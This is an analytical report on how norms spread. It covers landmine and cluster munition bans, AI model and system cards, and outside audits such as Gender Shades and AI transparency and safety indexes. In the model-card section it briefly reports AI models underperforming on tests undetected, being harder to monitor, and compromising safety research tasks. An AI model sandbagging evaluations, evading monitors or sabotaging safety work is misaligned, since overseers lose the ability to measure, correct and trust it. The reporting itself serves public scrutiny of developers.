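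The Pentagon responded to the cluster munitions treaty with its own standard. Weeks after the Dublin talks, it promised that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017, with the deadline a year away and no adequate replacement ready, it dropped the commitment.

### Textron's exit

In August 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making its Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The stigma against cluster munitions had affected a company whose government never signed the treaty banning them, but it did so through customers and export licences. Textron cited falling orders and said the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. It had no buyers at home, so it depended on exports that politicians had become embarrassed to approve. That May, the White House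 had suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports that the Saudi-led coalition was using Textron's weapon in populated parts of Yemen.

As far as anyone knows, the company's exit was permanent, but it did not end the American government's demand for cluster munitions. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, according to The National (2026). In September 2025, however, Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International (2026). In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

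### Stigma or obsolescence?

Richard Price, a political scientist, explained the success of the campaign against mines in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Before the campaign, he argued, anyone who objected to mines had to show why armies should give up a standard weapon. Campaigners reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to justify keeping mines. They did this by publicising the number of civilian victims and tying mines to norms that governments already accepted, such as the duty to spare civilians and the taboo on chemical weapons. American behaviour fits this account well. The United States defended its mines by pointing to Korea as a special case, and seldom claimed that they were an ordinary weapon.

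In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower examines whether treaties can change states' conduct when the strongest states reject them. According to a review in E-International Relations, he concludes that they can, with qualifications. Several non-members partly adopted the mine ban and accepted that they should eventually give up mines. They had to respond to expectations they officially rejected, whereas a theory based on power alone would suggest they could ignore the norm. Bower also found non-members trying to escape the ban by promoting weaker legal arrangements. In an earlier article, he called mines a hard case for his theory because major powers had military reasons to keep them.

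The rival view, that mines were an easy case because they had little military value left, has considerable support. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a military study of 26 conflicts which concluded that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome, and fifteen retired American commanders told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Officers in the countries that have now left the treaty were saying similar things until recently. Finland's armed forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard mines as a critical capability. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that far more efficient weapons were available, and Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no need to leave the treaty.

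It is hard to separate the effect of stigma from that of mines' low military value, because campaigners themselves argued that mines were of little use and won partly by persuading generals of this. But if mines had simply become obsolete, one would expect armies to give them up quietly, and Washington would not have fought for a Korean exception. Russia's heavy use of mines in Ukraine since 2022 also shows that at least one large army still values them. Comparison with cluster munitions suggests that both explanations are partly right. Campaigners used much the same methods and moral argument against both weapons, but cluster munitions are more useful against troops or vehicles spread over a wide area, and fewer major users gave them up. Stigma seems to have worked best where armies gave up little military advantage by complying.

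### The reversal

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made complying with weapons treaties look riskier. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) records that Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. This single exit doesn't show that the cluster munitions norm is stronger than the landmine norm, because Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the cluster munitions treaty and so could not leave it.

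Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and Finland announced its own plan to leave on 1 April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes them as the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the mine ban until its war with Russia ended, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

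The departing states plan to do what the treaty prohibited. Finland is restarting domestic landmine production (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). It has set aside €100 million for a million mines (WP Tech, 2026, *Graniczą z Rosją. Chcą kupić milion min przeciwpiechotnych*), which would roughly replace those it finished destroying under the treaty in 2015.

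The treaty's exit clause is a likely reason for a country to leave even when its own generals see no need for mines. Withdrawal takes six months, and a country that is at war when the six months are up stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine's neighbours can see from its position what that would mean. A government that thinks it might want mines in a future war has to leave while it is still at peace, so a clause meant to hold members in place during a war gave the most exposed of them a reason to leave early. Finland's prime minister said almost exactly this when he explained that the country faced no immediate military threat and that withdrawing would let it prepare.

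The five had also been slow to join. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined over the next two years, and Finland and Poland waited until 2012. Threshold models predict that the most reluctant adopters will leave first, and these five did, within months of one another. But their border with Russia explains both why they joined late and why they left early, so the pattern supports the models less than it appears to.

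Like Estonia, Norway borders Russia, but it helped create both treaties and has stayed in both. It may feel safer than Estonia because its border is short and lies in the Arctic. Still, leaving would be more embarrassing for a government that has spent thirty years promoting a ban than for one that joined late. AI developers probably face the most similar pressure when a rival seems about to pull ahead, and those that helped write a norm may be the most likely to keep it then.

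Leaving did little harm to the five governments' reputations. At least 22 member states and the group of African states criticised them, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the public reaction of other members "relatively muted". Most of the critics were far from Russia, and several of the others were military allies of the departing states and did not want to quarrel with them during a war in Europe. Stigma depends on governments being willing to criticise, and those whose opinion mattered most to Estonia or Poland had strong reasons to be understanding.

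The norm has nonetheless held among most states that accepted it. In December 2026 the mine ban still had 162 members and the cluster munitions treaty had 112. The states that left gave formal notice and waited out the required six months instead of quietly breaking the rules. They publicly cited the threat from Russia as their reason and did not argue that mines had become acceptable weapons in general.

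## Did model cards change what leading developers publish?

A model card describes an AI model's uses, tests and limits. Publishing one is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a weapon is for an army, so the model card ought to be one of the easier norms to spread. In 2018 AI companies had no standard way to report this information. The leading developers now all publish something they call a model card or a system card, although it differs a good deal from what researchers first proposed.

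### Datasheets and model cards

The idea behind model cards began with datasets. In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets used to train and test AI systems. Its questions fall into seven groups, from why the dataset was created to who will maintain it.

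Companies influenced the dataset template by Gebru and colleagues before it could affect their own practices. Product teams at two large American technology companies tried out its questions and tended to avoid those about law and ethics when they were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues deleted the section and raised these matters elsewhere. After hearing from lawyers, they also stopped asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead.

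*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to trained models. It proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages, in nine sections, and included two example cards, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

A card opens with model details, such as who built the model, when, and where to send comments. The intended use section lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind and the uses it considers unsuitable. The smile detector's card recommends it for finding cheerful photographs and warns against using it to judge emotions. The factors section covers anything that might make the model work worse for some people or in some conditions, such as age, skin type or poor lighting. The metrics section explains which performance measures the developer chose and why. Separate sections describe the evaluation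 data and the training data. A company that cannot reveal its training data should at least give basic details of how the data is distributed across groups.

The main section, "quantitative analyses", reports results by group and by combinations of groups, because an average score can hide bad results for a minority. For example, when the smile detector judged that an older man was smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The last two sections, "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations", cover the risks of using the model and the gaps in its testing.

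The other sample card was for a filter that scores comments for abuse. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but a later version improved. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that routine cards would help teams find such problems sooner. They also warned that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and suggested supplementing cards with outside audits.

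### Insiders with an idea

Eight of the nine people who proposed model cards worked at Google, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto. Google was not a small actor, but its researchers had no power over other companies' customers, so they could only publish the idea and hope that others would adopt it. The case is therefore decent evidence that a norm can spread by demonstration, but weak evidence that outsiders can start one. Other developers probably saw Google's researchers as technical peers, and theories of norm diffusion predict that copying is most likely among peers.

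Datasheets are a slightly better example of small actors' influence than model cards. University researchers and a member of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, developed them with people at Google and Microsoft, but much of the research took place while three of them were at Microsoft. By January 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets in their product teams.

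Similar proposals appeared at about the same time, including IBM's factsheets for AI services and a "nutrition label" for datasets. If Mitchell's team had published nothing, AI companies would probably still have ended up with some kind of documentation under another name.

### How cards spread

OpenAI published a model card for the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, about a year after the proposal, and credited Mitchell and colleagues as the inspiration. It published a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic eventually adopted the term "system card", while Google, Meta and xAI kept "model card". *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compares recent documentation from all five companies.

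The model-sharing platform Hugging Face spread the format to thousands of smaller developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) links this to the format's creators moving from Google to Hugging Face, which made the card a text file attached to a model. The platform also offers a guidebook and a web tool for writing cards, both listed in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Its template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers may leave them out.

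### A current card against the template

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. The card is more than 200 pages long.

| 2019 template | Claude Fable 5.1 card |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date and a support page |
| Intended use | Link to a separate policy on prohibited uses |
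| Factors | No such section |
| Metrics | Explanations under each test |
| Evaluation data | Public benchmarks and Anthropic's own tests |
| Training data | Less than a page |
| Quantitative analyses | Most of the card, with little on groups of people |
| Ethical considerations | No such section, but long chapters on misuse and harm |
| Caveats and recommendations | Sections on blind spots and reliability |

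Most of the card covers topics that the original proposal did not. Anthropic devotes 49 pages to whether the model behaves as intended, 31 to catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and 27 to the model's welfare. A test for social stereotypes gets about three pages, and performance in different languages gets about two. These two sections come closest to the breakdowns by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

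Technology explains part of this. A smile detector does one thing, so its developer can list the people it might fail, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for a short list. A model that can break into computer networks also raises more urgent questions than one that misreads a photograph.

Leading developers now publish little about their training data, and technology does not explain why. Anthropic describes its data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", other datasets and synthetic data, and adds a few sentences on how it collects and filters web pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in a single sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. Neither company's training data section includes the basic figures on groups that the template requested even from secretive companies.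 *Behold Mythos!*, a news item on the earlier Claude Fable 5, also lists the model's parameter count and architecture as undisclosed.

Still, developers now publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and that, when instructed to, it could underperform on tests without being caught. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to its card, and used it in September to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to keep cards current with their models in much this way.

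### Measuring what cards contain

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a card of some kind for 498 models, but safety-specific fields for only 376. Many of the safety passages were disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone had tested the model.

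The amount of safety documentation depended on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms than those for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety documentation. This counts against customer demand as the cause, at least on an open platform, because demand should have produced fuller cards for popular models. *What's documented in AI?*, which covers some 32,000 cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so a developer may benefit from writing one, but few seem to have responded to that incentive.

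Less popular models probably have thinner cards, but the evidence is poor. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports that an automated scan of about 98,000 models on Hugging Face found documented limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. The scan found no statement of intended use for any model, which suggests that the software missed a good deal. *Learning From the Best* (2026) gives a better picture of popular models because it is based on reading cards by hand. It reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had explicit material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

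Mamirov and colleagues scored the public documentation of 50 models, including those of frontier developers. Their software searched the web for evidence on each topic, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI earned about 80% of the available points, while most providers earned less than 60%. Deceptive behaviour was the worst-covered topic, with the 50 models together losing 148 of the 200 available points. They lost 124 points on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

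These scores reward detail, whether or not it is accurate. The weights also show how much expectations have changed since 2018. Fairness and bias, the main concern of the original proposal, count for 3 points out of 100.

Reading a model card closely can reveal problems that a score misses. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results because those results depend on internal tools or very large computing budgets. Anthropic included British government testers' finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but Simula objected that such setbacks got little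 prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about how its models compare with competitors'.

The same card contains perhaps the best evidence that publishing one can change a company's conduct. Anthropic had made Fable 5 less effective at helping people build rival frontier models, and disclosed in the card that users would not see when this happened. A reader of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, quoted the passage within an hour of someone posting the *System Card* there. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that the company revised its description of the safeguard on 11 June, two days after publication. Under the new version, such requests go to an Opus model, and Anthropic noted that the safeguard now worked like its others, which were visible to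 users. The timing suggests that criticism contributed to the change, and critics could hardly have objected so soon if Anthropic had not disclosed the safeguard.

### When Google was late

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. In 2023 it had publicly promised the White House that its reports would cover safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing (Fortune, 2025), and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 April 2025 Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but it had still not published them a week later.

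Google published a card later that month, and an AI governance expert criticised it as meagre. Google said it would release a fuller safety report only once per model family. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the longer technical report, came out on 17 June, nearly three months after the model. Other developers also cut back that spring. Critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 similarly thin, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported.

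The criticism, and Google's attempts to answer it, suggest that publishing model cards was more than a habit. OpenAI's excuse also implied that a frontier model should have a report, much as Washington's request for an exception in Korea implied that using land mines needed justification. By 2025 there was a norm, though breaking it for a few weeks did Google no obvious harm.

Google has since published its model cards more promptly. It released the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) on the same day as the model, in November 2025, and wrote in it that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards through Gemini 4 Argon and into November 2026. Embarrassment may have contributed, but Google had also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in summer 2025, so the law is at least as good an explanation.

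Some of the newer cards contain little information of their own. For the acceptable uses of Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the card for *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. That card refers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which refers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which refers to the one for Gemini 3 Pro. The cards use the same chain of references to explain how Google evaluates the model's safety. Related models may well share policies, but a reader has to open five documents to reach a text that Google wrote nine months earlier for a different model.

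### From custom to European law

A recital in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is a non-binding introductory passage, encourages developers of open-source AI tools to use model cards and data sheets. The Act's binding duties require much of the same information. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matched the draft Act's requirements, such as describing a model's capabilities and limitations, to model and data cards.

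Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators. They must also tell businesses that build on a model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

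The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers a model's architecture and size, intended uses, training data sources, measures to detect bias in the data, and computing power and energy use. It separates what a company must give to businesses that use the model from what it must give to regulators on request. European officials can therefore obtain some of the information that has disappeared from public cards. Because companies don't have to publish the form, the people a model affects, whom Mitchell and colleagues also intended model cards to inform, can't obtain that information.

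Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), version 1 for its open Gemma 4 models, is dated 31 July 2026. Google had published the main Gemma 4 card on 2 April. The Act allowed the European Commission to start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, so the summary came two days before Google could be fined for not having one. OpenAI followed a similar timetable in Italy in 2023, when its access to the market was at stake.

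### How much credit the template deserves

As a format, model cards have succeeded about as well as a voluntary norm can, but their content has changed so much that it needs to be judged separately. Frontier developers report far more about dangerous capabilities than the template required, though little of that is due to the template. Anthropic organises its chapter on catastrophic risk around its own safety policy, and the promises that governments obtained in 2023 and 2024 included safety reporting. Frontier developers have largely dropped the template's distinctive requirement, which was to break down results by the groups of people a model might fail.

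The practice seems to have lasted so far. OpenAI has published cards for seven years, and Google resumed after its lapse. But the EU now requires much of the documentation, and Anthropic cites both the EU code and a California transparency law in its Fable 5.1 card. Chae and colleagues note that the duties to disclose safety risks mainly cover models above very high thresholds of training compute, 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Smaller models are now a better test of whether the norm survives without legal pressure, and the quality of their cards still depends mostly on which company wrote them.

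## Do outside audits and rankings change company behaviour?

Developers write their own model cards, which is why Mitchell and colleagues wanted outside audits to supplement them. Outsiders have scrutinised AI companies mainly by testing a product for one fault and publishing the results with the company's name, or by grading companies on dozens of practices and ranking them. The clearest company response so far was to a single-fault test of face analysis software sold years before today's frontier models existed.

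### Gender Shades

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph of a face whether the person is a man or a woman. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. She and Timnit Gebru published the results in 2018 in a paper called *Gender Shades*.

Developers usually tested such programs on collections of faces that were mostly male and light-skinned. In one collection, 77.4% of the faces were male, and in another, 94.6% had lighter skin. A program could make errors on many dark-skinned women and still score well on average. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. They classified skin type on a scale that dermatologists use, then calculated separate error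 rates for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

The researchers didn't need the companies' cooperation. All three sold software developers access to their programs, so the researchers could submit photographs as any customer would.

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++, without naming the companies in the text, and told them when it would become public. Security researchers follow much the same procedure in coordinated disclosure. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the private notice, early enough for Buolamwini to present the new version's results alongside her own. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190.

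*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named, Amazon and the small face recognition firm Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the error rates for the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
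| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.37 |

The three companies named in the audit improved most on darker women, the group for which it had found their highest error rates. Error rates for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter men barely changed. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not have to make their products worse for anyone else.

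IBM repeated the audit itself and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% in their retest. IBM had counted only the photographs for which its program was more than 99% confident. Without an outside retest, readers could reasonably have thought that IBM had nearly solved the problem.

### Named and unnamed companies

Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos as well as the three companies named in the audit, which helps separate the audit's effect from industry-wide improvement. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have had accuracy gaps between groups about as small as the named companies' by August 2018. Instead, Amazon's gap was nearly as wide as those of IBM and Face++ before the audit.

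The comparison is limited because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. For Amazon, this is hard to believe. To have narrowed its gap by as many points as Face++ did, Amazon would have had to start with a gap of about 61 points, which means getting its worst-served group wrong more often than random guessing would. Even to match IBM, which improved the least of the three, it would have had to start at about 49 points, or roughly the error rate of random guessing for that group. Kairos could have matched IBM from a starting gap of about 40 points, which is bad but possible, so its result is weaker evidence.

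The five companies differed in more than whether they had been named. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after it emerged that police were using its program, and Amazon responded defensively to a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It may simply have been a more stubborn company. Kairos's founder, by contrast, wrote publicly about the original audit and said the problem mattered to him personally, but his program still had a gap of 22.5 points six months later.

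Anyone at Amazon or Kairos could have read about the audit in The New York Times, so general awareness of the problem was evidently not enough. Besides bad publicity, the named companies had measurements of their own products and about seven weeks' warning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from embarrassment and how much from being told exactly what was wrong. The two may have reinforced each other, since each company could see that its competitors were in the same paper and might fix their products first.

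Gender Shades does very well on the other tests of influence. The changes came within seven months of the private notice. When IBM and Microsoft announced their new versions, both referred to the audit and claimed improvements for its categories, which combined gender with skin type. Buolamwini had an interest in finding that her audit had worked, but *Gender Shades* contains enough detail for others to rebuild the benchmark and check. The same detail could also have let a company tune its program to faces like those in the benchmark without improving it much for anyone else.

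### What became of the products

Later evidence suggests that the companies had fixed a specific fault but that the industry had a wider problem. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

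IBM tried to do better by assembling a more varied collection of faces, called Diversity in Faces, from photographs that Flickr users had posted under open licences. This caused a new problem, because the people in the photographs had never agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020, during large protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market and shut down its service. Amazon said it would stop police from using its program for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law on it. By then, Amazon shareholders had cited the audit in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. But the companies acted two years after the audit and within weeks of the start of the protests,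 which are a far more obvious cause.

### A score out of 100

The Foundation Model Transparency Index was much broader. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies can build products. Stanford researchers and colleagues elsewhere launched the index in October 2023 and scored companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the example of whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. Other indicators cover the computing power used in training, the tests for risks before release, and how the company enforces its rules for users.

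| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched for public information, scored it, and gave the companies a chance to object. For the second, they kept the same indicators but asked each company to submit a report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company scored in both editions disclosed something new.

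This is the best evidence that the index changed what companies do. The two editions were only about six months apart, and so many companies probably would not have answered those particular questions in that time if nobody had asked. But the companies gave up little by disclosing much of what they added. Several said they had not used human labour to create training data, and others clarified how they enforced their usage policies. Some gave up more by revealing for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

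The average then fell by 17 points. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed, but the two averages are hard to compare. The researchers had rewritten the indicators to cover newer practices such as training on synthetic data, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they also raised the standard for several of them. They scored four companies for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 points each. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5.

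Some companies also stopped writing their own reports. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had submitted one, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. For the 2025 edition, the researchers had to compile reports for both, and for four newcomers, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Mistral's score fell by 37 points but Anthropic's fell by only 5, so declining to write a report did not always lower a company's score by much.

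The differences between companies are more informative than the average, because all the companies faced the same new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the two most transparent in 2023 to the two least transparent in 2025. Some reductions in disclosure were unrelated to the new indicators. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but published none of them for its new model a year later.

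The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so it is too early to say whether the decline has continued.

### Safe in the middle

The companies in the 2025 edition fall into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78 points, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

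Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. This fits theories of emulation, since a company that copies its peers to look respectable can stop once it looks like them. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all wrote their own reports and still ranked in the middle, so a lack of reports doesn't explain the result.

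The three leaders all sell mainly to businesses, so customer demand may have raised their scores more than the index did. They also don't train the most capable models, so their answers to the index's questions probably reveal less that rivals could use. But Amazon also focuses on business customers and scored far lower, so customer demand can't be the whole explanation.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 points.

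The largest developers have a strong reason to stay quiet about training data, which is among the subjects that companies in the index disclose least. Authors and publishers have sued several of these developers for copying, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case in 2025. Gaining one more point on a university's index is not worth the legal risk of giving future plaintiffs a list of sources.

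The index may have more influence through law than through embarrassment. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 edition informed the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. If so, small actors wrote the questions, and a regulator with market power will require companies to answer them. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher in 2025 than those that had not, although companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

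### Grading companies on safety

Outsiders want more from developers than transparency. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has graded companies on safety since November 2024. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and graded nine companies in six areas.

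In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4. According to the institute's summary, six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, which concerns their plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

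Grades in the Future of Life Institute's index have risen since the first edition. Anthropic led that edition with a C, and the other five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got a D+ or lower, according to a report quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had meanwhile weakened or dropped what may be their most important promises, which were to pause if their models came close to specified dangers. It also found that five companies had published or updated fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The law therefore explains the fuller policies at least as well as the index does.

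Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, thinks the index is having an effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports his claim that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that five of the nine had completed it, though hardly any were interested at first. Answering a survey is some evidence that a company cares how it looks, but weak evidence that it has changed anything, and Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying that his project works.

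All three companies that failed were among the four that didn't answer. This may be partly because companies that answer give the reviewers more to credit. It could also mean the index has the least influence on the companies it grades worst. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Axios also noted that the panel included several prominent researchers and advocates who are deeply worried about advanced AI. A company that dislikes its grade can therefore dispute the standard instead of meeting it. Microsoft would have found it much harder to do that with its error rate for dark-skinned women.

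AI Lab Watch was a smaller attempt at the same thing. Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website in 2024, without funding or an organisation behind him, to list what companies should do about extreme risks and score them on it. He was pessimistic about its influence from the start. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised weeks earlier he was "not on track" to get it. He launched the site anyway, largely to find out whether it was worth continuing.

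After rebuilding the scorecard in 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, "I don't feel great about the numbers," though he thought they were much better than nothing. One reader asked him what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. That month he also noted that xAI had not replied to an article in which he called its new safety policy "dreadful", according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*. People inside the companies may have read the scorecard and been influenced by it, but he didn't claim that they were.

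### Why one fault moved companies more than a grade

Gender Shades gave companies information they could use. Microsoft may well have been unaware of how much worse its program was for dark-skinned women, and once it knew, it had a commercial reason to fix the program. A low transparency score gives OpenAI no new information about its training data, which it has chosen not to disclose. If demonstrations work mainly by informing developers, a test that uncovers an unknown fault should change company behaviour more than a score that records a deliberate choice.

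The fault was also easy to fix, and fixing it improved the product. All three companies did so within about six months of the private notice, apparently in large part by training on more varied faces. Stein-Perlman asked for harder changes. One of his categories was whether companies were preparing to protect their models from theft by the world's most capable hacking agencies. No company scored above 5%, and a routine update can't fix that. In early 2025 Stein-Perlman wrote that leaders' reluctance to do "moderately costly things" held back safety at Google DeepMind and Anthropic more than a shortage of good plans did. A scorecard does little to change that reluctance unless customers, employees or legislators act on it.

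Combining many practices into one score weakens the pressure to change any one of them. A company that fixes a serious omission on the transparency index gains one point out of 100, the same as for a trivial one. It can raise its score by fixing whatever is easiest, or do nothing and stay mid-ranked alongside its competitors. IBM, by contrast, stood out in 2018, when it was one of three companies named in a national newspaper and had the widest gap.

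The fault also violated a norm that nearly everyone already accepted. A product that works worse for black women than for white men looks like discrimination, and no company wanted to defend it. People agree much less on how a developer should prepare to control an AI system more capable than humans, so a poor grade on that is less embarrassing.

The burden an audit or ranking places on companies may matter more than its breadth. The transparency index was as broad in 2024 as in 2023, yet companies gave the researchers a good deal of new information when doing so was little burden. Gender Shades might not have worked as well on a frontier developer's main business, because guessing the gender of faces was a minor product for IBM and Microsoft, and IBM later gave up the whole line.

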